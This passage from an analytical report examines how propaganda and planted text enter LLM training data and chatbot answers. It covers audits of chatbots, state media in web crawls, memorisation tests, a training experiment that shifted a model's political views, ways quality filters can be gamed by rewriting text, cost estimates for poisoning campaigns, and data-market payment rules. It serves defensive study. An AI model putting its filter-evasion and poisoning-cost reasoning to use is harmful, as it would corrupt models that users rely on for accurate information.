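| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 30 questions on 15 recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran | Six chatbots | About 75% debunked the story |
| GDI, October 2026 | Subjects that pro-Kremlin sites cover and mainstream media don't | Two models | 70% and 71% repeated the claim |

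Suppose a chatbot repeats 2 per cent of well-known false claims and 70 per cent of obscure ones. A test that uses only obscure claims would give 70 per cent, and a test with nine well-known claims for every obscure one would give about 9 per cent. Neither figure would measure how often ordinary users see propaganda, which depends on what they ask.

The highest rates come from *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a study commissioned by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which chose its subjects because they were data voids. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says it had not. Mistral Large answered eight times, sometimes saying there was no evidence and sometimes stating the capture as a fact.

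GDI counts an answer as repeating a claim even if it attributes the claim to Moscow or warns that it is unconfirmed. Claude Sonnet 5 presented the claim as true in 28 per cent of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 48 per cent. Therefore, about 20 per cent of all Claude's answers and 34 per cent of all Mistral's would mislead a reader outright.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) has the most useful comparison, because it also covers search engines. NPR asked, for example, why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot corrected the false premise. Overall, chatbots left a false story unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. The AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than the ordinary results. Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use, which is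 probably true, but the same objection applies to every audit in the table.

The Demos study looked at the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian operation under sanctions. Miller, who led the research, reports in *AI Manipulation* (2026) that 16.6 per cent of 3,000 chatbot answers served the operation's aim. Another 30.9 per cent discussed its claims without saying that the source was under sanctions or illegitimate. He also reports that 98 per cent of the operation's pages let AI crawlers take unlimited text. This is weak evidence of a plan to reach chatbots, since a website that sets no rules for crawlers allows the same thing. *Haversack of RAG*, a critical blog post by flyingpenguin, accepts that chatbots go along with leading questions about one time in six, but argues that Demos has not shown that Russia rigged the sites to influence them.

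Reporters Without Borders asked six chatbots for news from RT, Sputnik and other Russian outlets under EU sanctions, and three supplied full summaries, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026). This shows that some chatbots will retrieve propaganda on request, but not that they repeat it when users haven't asked for it.

### Blocking the sites is not enough

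Developers can block known propaganda sites from a chatbot's search tool, which DFRLab considers a remedy for propaganda that chatbots retrieve through search. GDI tried this with Claude and a list of 191 sites. Blocking them reduced the number of answers with these sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to one. But Claude agreed with the false claims about as often as before, 10 times without the list and 13 times with it. The test was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

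A likely reason is that the same claims also appear elsewhere. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders read 2,183 search results in nine languages and marked those that supported a Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist of propaganda sites missed most of the marked pages, because mainstream sites carry such material too.

The Institute of the Estonian Language tested 60 models without web access on 75 questions about Russian propaganda, according to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest, and Mistral's were in the bottom third. Another Claude model graded the answers and might have favoured other Claude models, although disinformation experts checked its grading. The benchmark shows that models differ even when they can't search, but it doesn't show why. A model may do badly because it was trained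 on more propaganda, or because its developer did less fine-tuning on how to handle it.

### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

DFRLab looked for Pravda's text in Common Crawl, where anyone can check which pages the crawler has stored. Common Crawl held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab thinks the crawler had begun to treat the site as more valuable, which would fit Common Crawl's practice of taking more pages from well-linked sites. The site itself grew even faster, so the crawler was collecting only part of it.

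This is good evidence that the articles are present, but their share of the data is small. Even if all 40,000 were in one Common Crawl batch, they would make up 0.002 per cent of it, and any developer who used the batch would filter it first. DFRLab nonetheless predicts that the articles "will almost certainly skew" models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. It cites the 250-document experiment, but that experiment planted a backdoor that made models output gibberish, not a political belief. The 40,000 articles also cover many stories, so few claims are likely to appear in the thousands of documents that seem to be needed to teach a model a new belief.

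The crawler was less successful with Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that publish Chinese state media material under other names. Glassbridge's pages load their articles with JavaScript code that Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run, so the archived pages that DFRLab checked contained no article text. Glassbridge was therefore probably not designed for crawlers.

### What had Llama memorised?

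To test whether a model had absorbed an article in training, DFRLab used the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta released without the fine-tuning that makes a chatbot. DFRLab gave the model the article's first sentence and checked whether it continued with the original text. A model that can do this was almost certainly trained on the article or a copy of it.

The model reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 RT article about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl stored that article at least 17 times that year. The model also reproduced a press release from CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, about its documentary on the Iraq War. Glassbridge's sites host press releases as plain text that crawlers can read, but PR Newswire also carried this one, so the model may not have learned it from Glassbridge.

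DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any text from RRN, a site run by the long-standing Russian operation Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had stored nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab concludes, correctly, that being in the archive doesn't guarantee that a model will ingest the text, but the test can't show whether this model ingested RRN's. Meta may have filtered it out, or the model may have been trained on it only once and not memorised it, as happens with most training text. The RT article had many stored copies, which made memorisation more likely.

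None of this shows whether any model has absorbed Pravda's text. Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. Common Crawl still had only 37 of the English site's articles almost a year later, so the archive could have supplied hardly any of them for the model's training. DFRLab acknowledges that it could not test Pravda for this reason. It therefore bases its statement that training data "has already been compromised" on Pravda's pages being in an archive and on text absorbed from other sources.

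### State media in the open

Covert networks supply far less text than the outlets that governments run openly. For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched the FineWeb training dataset for state media. The English part contains 8.26 million pages from Russian state outlets, collected between 2013 and 2025. That total, which counts a page again each time it appeared in a new batch, is about 200 times the number of English Pravda pages in the unfiltered archive.

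Li and colleagues found that outlets under government control supplied 39 per cent of English state media pages in 2013 and 93 per cent in 2025. The rest came from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. Most of the recent jump happened because independent broadcasters began to block crawlers, not because governments published more. Part of the rise also comes from applying 2025 ratings to every year, since the agency that runs Voice of America changed from independent to controlled in 2025. With the 2022 ratings, the share rises from 33 to 82 per cent.

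State media as a whole also fell from 0.36 to 0.19 per cent of English pages over the same years. Controlled outlets therefore rose from about 0.14 to about 0.18 per cent of all English pages, a much smaller change.

State media make up a far larger share of the text in some smaller languages. They account for 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb's multilingual version, and state-controlled outlets supply more than half of those. The share is around 8 per cent in Turkmen and Belarusian. Developers training a model in these languages have little other text to choose from.

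Li and colleagues also tested the effect of letting models retrieve state media, using four older models and 720 questions about disputed territories such as Crimea. A model's answers differed most between languages when it could retrieve only the English-language outlets of one claimant country. Pooling the outlets of all the claimants made the answers more consistent. But compared with no retrieval, state media made the models' English answers agree with Wikipedia less often in 8 of 16 tests and more often in two.

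### Chinese state media and what models say

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that state text changes models through training. The researchers searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset, for long overlaps with about 730,000 Chinese articles that the state had scripted or selected. Some of the articles were newspaper articles based on government scripts, and others came from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas.

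About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent of the total. That is 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention particular political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3 to 24 per cent.

Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest were on other websites that had copied or quoted the text, so a developer who removed every official site would miss most of it. Li and colleagues counted only pages on the outlets' own sites, which helps explain why they found that state media made up just 0.2 per cent of Chinese pages. That is about 12 per cent of 1.64 per cent.

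To test whether commercial models had absorbed text from Chinese state media, Waight and colleagues gave them the first ten words of 1,000 phrases typical of it. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of the Chinese web in general. The models had probably seen this text in training, although their developers haven't confirmed it.

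To measure the effect, the researchers continued training Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen little Chinese, on different sets of Chinese documents. After each stage, they fine-tuned it on ordinary English examples. When asked in Chinese, the model trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave an answer more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects had a weaker effect, and random Chinese web pages had the weakest. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it answered that China is a democratic country.

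The effect lasted through the fine-tuning, whereas most of the preference that Graf and colleagues planted with comments did not. But scripted articles made up a much larger share of this model's Chinese training data than they would of a commercial model's, so the experiment shows that such text can change answers but doesn't measure how much it already has.

Evidence about commercial models is less direct. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to the same questions, after the answers had been translated into one language. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time for questions unrelated to China. In a further test of 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of a language, models' answers in the local language were more favourable to the government where the press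 was less free.

Each of these results could have another cause. For example, people who write in Chinese may be more favourable to China than people who write in English, even without any scripts. Waight and colleagues admit that no single study settles the matter, but argue that state control of the media best explains the results together. Messing, a co-author, later repeated the main tests on current models, which still gave more favourable answers in Chinese and completed far more of the state media phrases than the older models had.

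The researchers believe this influence has been unintentional so far. China scripts its newspapers for its own citizens, and developers collect the text because it is free and plentiful. China also censors text that would contradict it. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a similar problem with Russian, where laws suppress views that differ from the state's on certain subjects, so the model's developers added special filters for Russian-language text. A foreign operation such as Pravda cannot censor the English-language web, so its articles compete with everything else published there.

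### Presence, absorption and effect

| Text | Presence in public archives | Absorption by a model | Effect on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pravda | About 40,000 English pages by November 2025 | Not shown | Chatbots sometimes cite it after a search; no effect through training shown |
| RT | Extensive | One article reproduced | Not measured separately |
| Doppelgänger's RRN | Nearly 10,000 pages | No sign in one test | Not measured |
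| Glassbridge | Empty pages, but readable press releases | One press release reproduced, possibly from another site | Not measured |
| Chinese state-coordinated media | 1.64% of Chinese documents in one dataset | Very likely | Shown in an experiment, probable in commercial models |
| Clock Tower X | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Influence operations have clearly achieved presence, the easiest of the three to establish. Absorption is certain for some state media text, but nobody has shown it for a network suspected of writing for machines. Effects through training are probable only for the output of a whole national media system, which is vastly larger than Pravda's. A smaller campaign would have a better chance in a language such as Uyghur or Belarusian, where it would compete with far less text, but most audits test chatbots in English.

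## What happens when developers raise the quality bar?

Developers can respond to spam, content farms and propaganda by keeping less of the web. They already do this, mainly because models trained on a small, well-chosen part of the web do better on tests. How a stricter filter affects adversaries depends on what it measures and why they publish.

### How a filter scores a page

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues built FineWeb from 96 Common Crawl batches (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024). To find good filtering rules, they compared a better and a worse version of the same 2013 batch. The worse version had more pages where few lines ended with a punctuation mark, so they dropped any page where no more than 12 per cent of lines did. They added similar rules about repeated lines and very short lines. Together the three rules removed about 22 per cent of the text and raised the average test score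 by about 1 per cent.

The worse version came from removing duplicates across all 96 batches at once. This left only a tenth of the 2013 batch, and the remaining text had more adverts and incoherent lists of keywords than the removed text. A likely reason is that good pages stay online for years and appear in many batches, while spam comes and goes. The researchers switched to removing duplicates within each batch.

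They then built a much stricter version called FineWeb-Edu. They used Llama 3 70B, a large language model, to rate the educational value of 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, with a focus on school-level knowledge. Running it on the whole dataset would have cost too much, so they trained a small classifier to imitate its ratings and kept every page that scored at least 3. This filter might keep an amateur's explanation of how bicycle gears work but remove a forum thread where riders compare gear cables.

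FineWeb-Edu has 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9 per cent of FineWeb's 15 trillion. The researchers trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on each dataset, using equal amounts of text. The FineWeb-Edu model scored 37 per cent on MMLU, a test of school and university subjects, and the FineWeb model scored 33 per cent. On ARC, a test of school science, they scored 57 and 46 per cent.

### How much text do developers throw away?

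The strictest of the three public pipelines in the Poison Fountain tests, DCLM, comes from Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*. They started with 240 trillion tokens and kept 3.8 trillion, or 1.6 per cent. To choose the curation threshold, they trained models with about 7 billion parameters on the pages that scored highest on their classifier:

| Pages kept | Score on 22 main tests | MMLU | Score on all 53 tests |
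|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 41.0 | 29.2% | 21.4 |
| Top 15% | 39.8 | 27.2% | 21.5 |
| Top 20% | 38.7 | 24.2% | 20.3 |

In the first and last columns, 0 is the score expected from guessing and 100 is a perfect score. On MMLU, guessing scores 25 per cent. The strictest threshold was best on the main tests and MMLU, but across all 53 tests it was no better than keeping the top 15 per cent.

The examples of good text used to train the classifier mattered more than the threshold. The best classifier learned from popular posts on the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five and from OpenHermes, a collection of instructions and answers written mostly by AI. When the researchers used Wikipedia articles instead and still kept the top 10 per cent, the main score fell from 41.0 to 35.7.

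They also tried keeping only the pages with the highest PageRank, the link-based measure, and got a worse model than with no such filter. Buying links may therefore help a page get crawled, but a developer has little reason to use links to decide whether to keep it.

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on the Allen Institute for AI's open models, gives a more recent example. The institute started with English and foreign pages from 104 Common Crawl batches:

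| Stage | Documents left | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 252.6 billion | 100% |
| After simple rules and language detection | 38.8 billion | 15.4% |
| After removing exact copies | 12.8 billion | 5.1% |
| After removing near copies and repeated passages | 9.7 billion | 3.8% |
| Used in pretraining | 3.15 billion | 1.2% |

In the last step, the institute sorted the pages into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 tiers by quality score, so a page about bicycles is compared only with other pages on its own topic. A curve for each topic, rather than a single pass mark, sets how often the model is trained on each tier. In the report's example, the bottom 40 per cent of pages are left out and the top 5 per cent appear seven times.

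This repetition improves the model when good text is scarce, but it could also help an attacker. A planted page in the top tier would appear seven times in training, although seven copies of one page may have less effect than seven different pages.

### What does the score measure?

Classifiers of this kind reward text that resembles the good examples and differs from the ordinary web. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that an ideal classifier would calculate:

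*quality score = G ÷ (G + W)*

*G* is how probable the text is among the good examples, and *W* is how probable it is in the unfiltered web collection. A page that is nine times as probable among the good examples as in the web collection scores 0.9. If two pages resemble the good examples equally well, the one that looks less like the rest of the web scores higher.

The researchers found that stricter filtering usually improved models' test scores but often made the models worse at predicting the good examples. They conclude that the filters work mainly by removing bad text, and that the "quality" the filters measure is close to how much a text resembles the good examples in style or subject.

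For *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia. They told it to keep the information and change only the presentation. The average score rose on all three public classifiers they tried, including FineWeb-Edu's, where it rose from 1.19 to 1.49. With the threshold at 3, between 5 and 7 per cent of pages that had scored 2 or less passed after the rewrite.

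The classifiers' errors come partly from the large model whose ratings they imitate. Students who rated 100 of the pages by the same written criteria scored them an average of 0.77 points lower than the model did. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller.

None of these scores measures whether a page is true or why somebody wrote it, and a language model can produce a clear, well-organised false article for a fraction of a cent. OLMo 3's classifier may even favour machine-written text, because its examples of good text include OpenHermes and two collections of chatbot conversations.

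Developers can add separate checks for dangerous content, but *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that harmful training data can pass safety screening.

### What do people do once they know the rule?

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children do better at school when their parents own many books. A school could choose pupils by the number of books at home, but parents who found out could fill the attic with books nobody reads. This illustrates Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

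The researchers model the problem as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The Contestant sees the rule and can pay to change what it measures. The Jury wants to judge the Contestant correctly as he was before the change, and he wants to be accepted without spending too much. His best strategy is simple:

*change if the cost of reaching the nearest acceptable version is less than the value of being accepted*

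Suppose a place at the school is worth $1,000 to a family and a book costs $10. The school wants children from homes with more than 200 books. If it sets the bar at 200, a family that starts with 101 will buy the other 99. If it sets the bar at 300, only families that already have more than 200 will find it worthwhile to buy the rest. The higher bar picks the right children, but many of their parents now have to buy more books to show that they already had over 200.

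A higher bar separates families by cost because those with fewer books have to spend more to reach it. It doesn't separate good web pages from bad ones this way, because rewriting a terrible page with a language model costs about the same as rewriting a mediocre one. A higher bar does let fewer rewritten pages through. When Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz raised FineWeb-Edu's threshold from 3 to 4, about 1 per cent of the rewritten pages still passed.

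A filter is harder to game if it measures something the adversary needs to keep. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They point out that a spammer whose message links to malware can't remove the link without defeating its purpose. Their classifier, which took into account how hard it is for spammers to change each feature, beat a standard one even when there was only a little gaming and the estimates of that difficulty were wrong.

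Similarly, a promoter has to keep the name of the gear cable, and a persuader has to keep the political claim. A developer could therefore look for many pages that make the same unusual claim, however well written. But honest people also praise gear cables and repeat surprising news, so the filter would need some way to distinguish them from promoters and persuaders.

The best rule can also be very hard to compute. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for cases like the books, but show that for more general costs, no efficient method can find even a good approximation unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a similar assumption, even finding a rule that no small change would improve can take impractically long.

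### Why a stricter filter stops sellers more than persuaders

Nobody has measured how sellers and persuaders respond when a developer tightens its filters. The rest of this section is an inference from the cost formulas given earlier.

A seller leaves when the price times the acceptance rate falls below the cost of producing each item. In the earlier example, a fake answer cost 2 cents to produce and brought in 5 cents on average when the buyer accepted one in 20. If stricter checks cut that to one in 200, each fake brings in half a cent on average, and submitting more of them only increases the seller's losses.

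A persuader's reward doesn't come from the developer, so a filter that is ten times stricter only means making ten times as many attempts. To get 250 planted comments into a training set, an attacker has to try about 67,000 pages with the loosest of the three public pipelines and 5 million with the strictest. At a tenth of a cent per attempt, those attempts would cost $67 and $5,000. By comparison, Israel's contract with Clock Tower X was worth $6 million.

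Changing a belief probably takes thousands of documents. To get 10,000 comments past the strictest of these filters, an attacker would have to try 200 million pages, which would cost $200,000. A government could still afford this, but 200 million pages is almost a tenth of a Common Crawl batch. If the filter were ten times stricter, the attacker would need nearly the whole batch. Strict filters may therefore stop this kind of campaign because the attacker would run out of suitable pages long before running out of money. Website owners would probably also notice comments on millions of pages.

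A persuader who publishes on his own sites doesn't face that limit. He can produce as many pages as he likes and write them to pass the filter, although the crawler may collect only some of them.

### What happened when Google raised its bar

Search engines have fought content farms for much longer than AI developers have. The best-known farm of the early 2010s was Demand Media, which owned the how-to site eHow. It paid freelancers to write articles that answered common searches, and sold advertising beside the articles. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2011) said its writers produced 2 million articles in a year. Its revenue in 2010 was $253 million.

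In February 2011, Google released Panda, a change to its ranking meant to push down low-quality sites. It noticeably affected 11.8 per cent of searches, according to Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011). eHow, the biggest content farm, seemed to escape at first. Weintraub's *Who got knocked in Google's algorithm update?* (2011) cited figures from the search consultancy Sistrix in which competitors such as Mahalo lost ground but eHow did not. One explanation is that eHow's articles looked more useful than theirs.

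In April, Google (2011) extended Panda to English-language searches worldwide and began to use data on which sites people had blocked. This round affected only about 2 per cent of American searches, but it reached more of the obscure low-quality sites. Sistrix then estimated that eHow's visibility in Google had fallen by 66 per cent. Demand Media called such estimates "significantly overstated", according to Adweek's *Demand Media*.

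Other figures also show a fall, but a smaller one. The Los Angeles Times' *Demand Media posts $6.4-million loss in fourth quarter* reports that the company's traffic fell nearly 25 per cent between January and July 2011. But its full-year revenue rose 28 per cent to a record $324.9 million, and page views across its sites rose 26 per cent, according to *Demand Media sees record revenue and page views* (2012). These totals could hide eHow's losses, because they include the company's other popular sites and compare 2011 with 2010, when the figures were much lower.

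eHow's American visitors fell from 70.5 million in March 2011 to 46.3 million in September 2013, according to Benton Institute's *Demand Media's eHow Learns Hard Lessons*. Demand Media (2015) reported that quarterly revenue from its content business had fallen from $33.6 million to $15.9 million in a year, while revenue from its online marketplaces grew from $7.7 million to $12.6 million. Its chief executive promised "high-quality and authoritative content". Google kept changing its ranking throughout this period and readers' habits changed too, so the decline can't all be attributed to Panda.

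This is roughly what the seller's formula predicts. Demand Media needed readers to make money, and when Google sent fewer, the company put more effort into other businesses. The Pravda network, by contrast, publishes in bulk and has few human readers to lose.

### The 2024 rule against mass-produced pages

In March 2024, Google banned what it calls scaled content abuse, which means publishing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings, whether people or software write them. Google later estimated that the policy and the broader ranking changes that came with it had together cut low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 45 per cent, but outsiders can't check that figure.

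Content farms still multiplied, as Jean-Marc Manach's counts of French AI news sites show. Many of these sites rely on Google Discover for readers, so some operators may have moved there when ordinary search became harder to exploit. AI also made articles much cheaper to produce, which would have attracted new farms under any policy.

The case of Brown Brothers Media suggests that acting against a specific content farm works better. But someone had to identify the company first, and by then its articles had been online long enough for crawlers to collect them.

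Google also has two advantages over a developer that filters training data. It can see how people respond to a site, for instance by blocking it, and it can correct a mistake within weeks. When Google missed eHow in February, it tried again in April. A developer that misses a content farm may not find out until after it has trained the model, and then has to wait for the next model to correct the mistake.

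### What do strict filters lose?

A filter that keeps 1 or 2 per cent of the web also discards a lot of honest writing. Penedo and colleagues measured how well models trained on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu could predict text from different sources. The FineWeb-Edu models did better on Wikipedia and academic papers. They did worse on text from the message board 4chan, which few developers will mind, but also on tweets in African American English, because the FineWeb-Edu filter selects for textbook prose.

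The filter also changes the balance of subjects. FineWeb-Edu has a larger share of pages about education, history and politics than FineWeb, and a smaller share about business, entertainment and travel. A developer that relies on such a filter therefore loses text in the areas where promoters are most active, such as restaurants and products, which people often ask chatbots about. Ranking pages within each topic, as OLMo 3's developers did, avoids part of this problem.

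Strict filters are harder to use in languages with less text. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes training a small model on 103 billion tokens in each of several languages. In most of them, training used each token at most twice. In Arabic, keeping only the top 20 per cent of the text meant repeating it five times, and keeping the top 10 per cent meant repeating it ten times. *Olmo 3* notes that the benefit of repeating text shrinks quickly after a handful of copies. Arabic has hundreds of millions of speakers, so the shortage of text must be far worse in Uyghur or Turkmen.

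A higher bar also hurts honest authors because they don't know their pages are being classified. In Hardt and colleagues' model, everyone knows the rule and can respond to it. On the web, a retired mechanic who writes about gears for other cyclists has no reason to think about a classifier. A spammer does, and tailors pages to pass it, so raising the bar can remove the mechanic's page and leave the spammer's.

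Raising the quality bar can make a false claim more prominent in the training data. Suppose 1,000 pages discuss a brand of gear cable, and a promoter planted 50 of them (5 per cent) to spread a false claim. A strict filter keeps 10 per cent of the other 950 pages, which leaves 95. If the promoter wrote the planted pages to suit the filter and 60 per cent of them pass, 30 remain, and they now make up 24 per cent of the remaining pages about the cable.

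The figures in this example are invented, and no published experiment seems to have measured this effect. The effect matters mainly for attempts to influence a model's beliefs. A backdoor depends more on the number of planted documents, which the filter still cuts from 50 to 30.

### Should developers publish their filters?

Commercial developers mostly keep their filters secret. Penedo and colleagues describe curation methods as "closely guarded trade secrets", which suggests developers do so more because of competition than security. The FineWeb, DataComp-LM and OLMo 3 teams have published their classifiers or the code and data used to build them.

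Publishing a filter clearly helps attackers in one way, because they can test their drafts on a copy and discard the ones that fail.

Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy is "not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the results. This applies more to sellers, who learn from every payment or rejection, than to persuaders, who rarely see any result. The researchers also accept that secrecy may sometimes be necessary for good accuracy.

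A secret filter may still resemble a public one. According to Penedo and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 and Phi-3 also used AI ratings to find educational text for their private datasets. An attacker could therefore test text on FineWeb-Edu's public classifier and expect some of the results to hold for the private filters, though nobody outside the companies can say how many.

Defenders have gained much from open filters. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found the classifiers' weakness for Wikipedia style because they could run the classifiers themselves. The estimates of how many planted comments or Poison Fountain pages survive also came from public pipelines. No comparable outside test exists for a commercial laboratory's filters. No one has documented a real campaign that used a public filter to prepare its text, although such a campaign would be hard to recognise.

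This evidence suggests that openness has so far helped defenders more than attackers. That could change if more persuaders start writing text to be used as training data, because a published classifier is useful to them as long as developers keep using it.

Developers can also disclose part of a rule. According to 9to5Google's *Google explains what its Panda algorithm is looking for*, Google described in general terms what it wanted after Panda, so honest publishers could improve their sites without seeing the algorithm. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) studies a formal version where the rule-maker reveals only that the true rule is one of several. Choosing the best set of rules to reveal can be too hard to compute, but a developer doesn't need the best set. It could publish its method and last year's classifier, then train a new classifier on different examples for the next model.

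## Can buyers pay in a way that makes cheating unprofitable?

A developer that buys data can filter it and also decide when and how to pay the seller. The right payment terms can make cheating unprofitable for a seller who only wants money. They work less well on a propagandist, who may be willing to sell at a loss, and have no effect on people who plant text on the open web, because the developer scrapes that text without a contract.

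### How large does a penalty have to be?

In the earlier example, a fake answer cost 2 cents to make, the buyer paid $1 for each answer, and 5 per cent of fakes got past the check. If the seller also pays a penalty for each fake the buyer catches, the formula becomes:

*profit per fake = acceptance rate × price − cost of production − (1 − acceptance rate) × penalty*

Without a penalty, the seller makes 3 cents per fake. The buyer catches 95 per cent of them, so a penalty of just over 3 cents for each fake caught removes the profit.

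The penalty has to be much larger if the check is worse. If half the fakes get through, it must be at least 96 cents, and if 90 per cent do, it must be at least $8.80. But the check also rejects some honest work. An honest seller who spends 80 cents on each answer and has 5 per cent of them wrongly rejected makes an average of 15 cents per answer before penalties. A 3-cent penalty barely changes that, but any penalty above $3 turns it into a loss. A buyer therefore can't make up for a very poor check with heavy fines, because honest sellers would lose money too.

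A penalty that only removes the profit might not deter a persuader. To get 250 documents accepted, the persuader would have to submit 5,000, but the payments for the accepted ones would cover the costs and the penalties. Even with a 30-cent penalty, getting the 250 documents accepted would cost only about $1,275.

### Sellers who return under new names

A penalty deters cheating only if the buyer can collect it. A seller with an empty account can abandon it and open another, so the buyer needs to hold something the seller doesn't want to lose, such as unpaid earnings or a deposit.

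Suppose the buyer requires a $20 deposit for each new account and keeps it if the seller cheats. To earn back the deposit at 3 cents per fake, a cheater has to submit about 670 fakes before the buyer closes the account. Honest sellers get their $20 back, but some can't afford to put it down, and the buyer has a financial reason to accuse people falsely.

Identity checks raised buyers' gains in Mano and colleagues' simulated data market because they make it harder for cheating sellers to return. The trade in borrowed Outlier accounts shows that people can get around these checks, but doing so takes time and money.

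The timing of detection also matters, because a fraudulent seller can sell the same file to many buyers at once. In a version of the simulation without checks before the sale, each seller of fakes harmed an average of 3.0 buyers per round, compared with 1.2 when a certifying body checked the data first.

Certification can also hurt honest sellers. When Mano and colleagues made it voluntary, 68 per cent of honest sellers joined and more than doubled their profits. The rest, mostly newcomers, sold almost nothing. Certified sellers stayed even when the fee rose so high that they earned slightly less than in a market without certification, because they would have lost nearly all their sales if they left.

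### Random audits and delayed payment

A buyer that delays payment has time to inspect the work. Suppose a seller delivers 1,000 answers for $1,000, and the buyer holds the money while an expert examines 20 answers chosen at random. If any of the 20 is fake, the buyer pays nothing for the whole batch.

A seller who fakes 100 of the 1,000 answers saves $78 in production costs but has about an 88 per cent chance of losing $1,000. Even a single fake doesn't pay, because it saves 78 cents and carries a 2 per cent chance of losing $1,000, an expected loss of $20. Examining one answer in 50 can therefore deter nearly all faking, as long as the expert is always right.

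Suppose instead that the expert flags 0.6 per cent of honest answers as fake, the false-positive rate that Prolific reports for its automated check. About 11 per cent of honest batches would then fail. If the buyer allows one flagged answer per batch, fewer than 1 per cent of honest batches fail, but the chance of catching the seller with 100 fakes drops to about 61 per cent. That is still high enough to make the fakes unprofitable. The delay also hurts workers who live on this income and can't easily wait a month for it.

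*Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (2026) studies buyers who can measure quality only roughly, using the data they have bought. Even when this check is noisy, a seller who would otherwise exaggerate can do about as well as possible by slightly understating the data's quality and adding a small markup. This result applies to data whose accuracy a buyer can measure statistically, and a Slack archive is difficult to measure that way.

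### Paying for usefulness

A buyer can also pay each seller the difference in value between models trained with and without their data. But *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) points out that two sellers with identical data would both earn nothing, because removing either one's data wouldn't make the model less valuable.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint reward, avoids this problem. The buyer adds the sellers' data one seller at a time, records how much each seller's data improves the result, and averages that improvement over every possible order. Suppose Anna and Ben sell identical archives of questions about bicycle repair, worth $600 to the buyer, and Carla sells photographs worth $400.

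| Order | Anna adds | Ben adds | Carla adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, Ben, Carla | $600 | $0 | $400 |
| Anna, Carla, Ben | $600 | $0 | $400 |
| Ben, Anna, Carla | $0 | $600 | $400 |
| Ben, Carla, Anna | $0 | $600 | $400 |
| Carla, Anna, Ben | $600 | $0 | $400 |
| Carla, Ben, Anna | $0 | $600 | $400 |
| **Average** | **$300** | **$300** | **$400** |

The payments add up to $1,000, the full value of the data. But with 20 sellers there are more than a million combinations of datasets, and the buyer may have to train a model on each. Researchers estimate the values from a random sample of orders, but even that is hardly practical when a single training run costs millions.

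Paying for usefulness discourages people from selling worthless data, but it doesn't deter a promoter whose articles teach the model a lot about bicycles and also praise one brand of gear cable. Unless the buyer tests the model on gear cables, the promoter gets paid for both the articles and the advertising in them.

### How copying raises a seller's pay

If Anna opens a second account and sells the same archive again, the buyer splits the $600 equally among three identical archives, so Anna gets $400 and Ben gets $200. With ten accounts, she would get about $545. The buyer still pays $600 in total, so all of Anna's extra money comes out of Ben's share.

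In an experiment in *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019), two parties supplied images of digits, and one entered up to four extra copies of its data. The copying party's total payment rose with each copy, and the honest party's payment fell.

*A Marketplace for Data* proposes paying less for data that resembles other data on sale. With one of its settings, each other identical archive on the market halves a seller's payment. Anna and Ben then get $150 each. If Anna adds a copy, her two accounts get $50 each, or $100 in total, so she loses $50 by copying. But even if nobody cheats, the three sellers receive $700 instead of $1,000. *A Marketplace for Data* proves that no payment rule can both pay out the full value and make copying unprofitable if the buyer doesn't know who owns which account.

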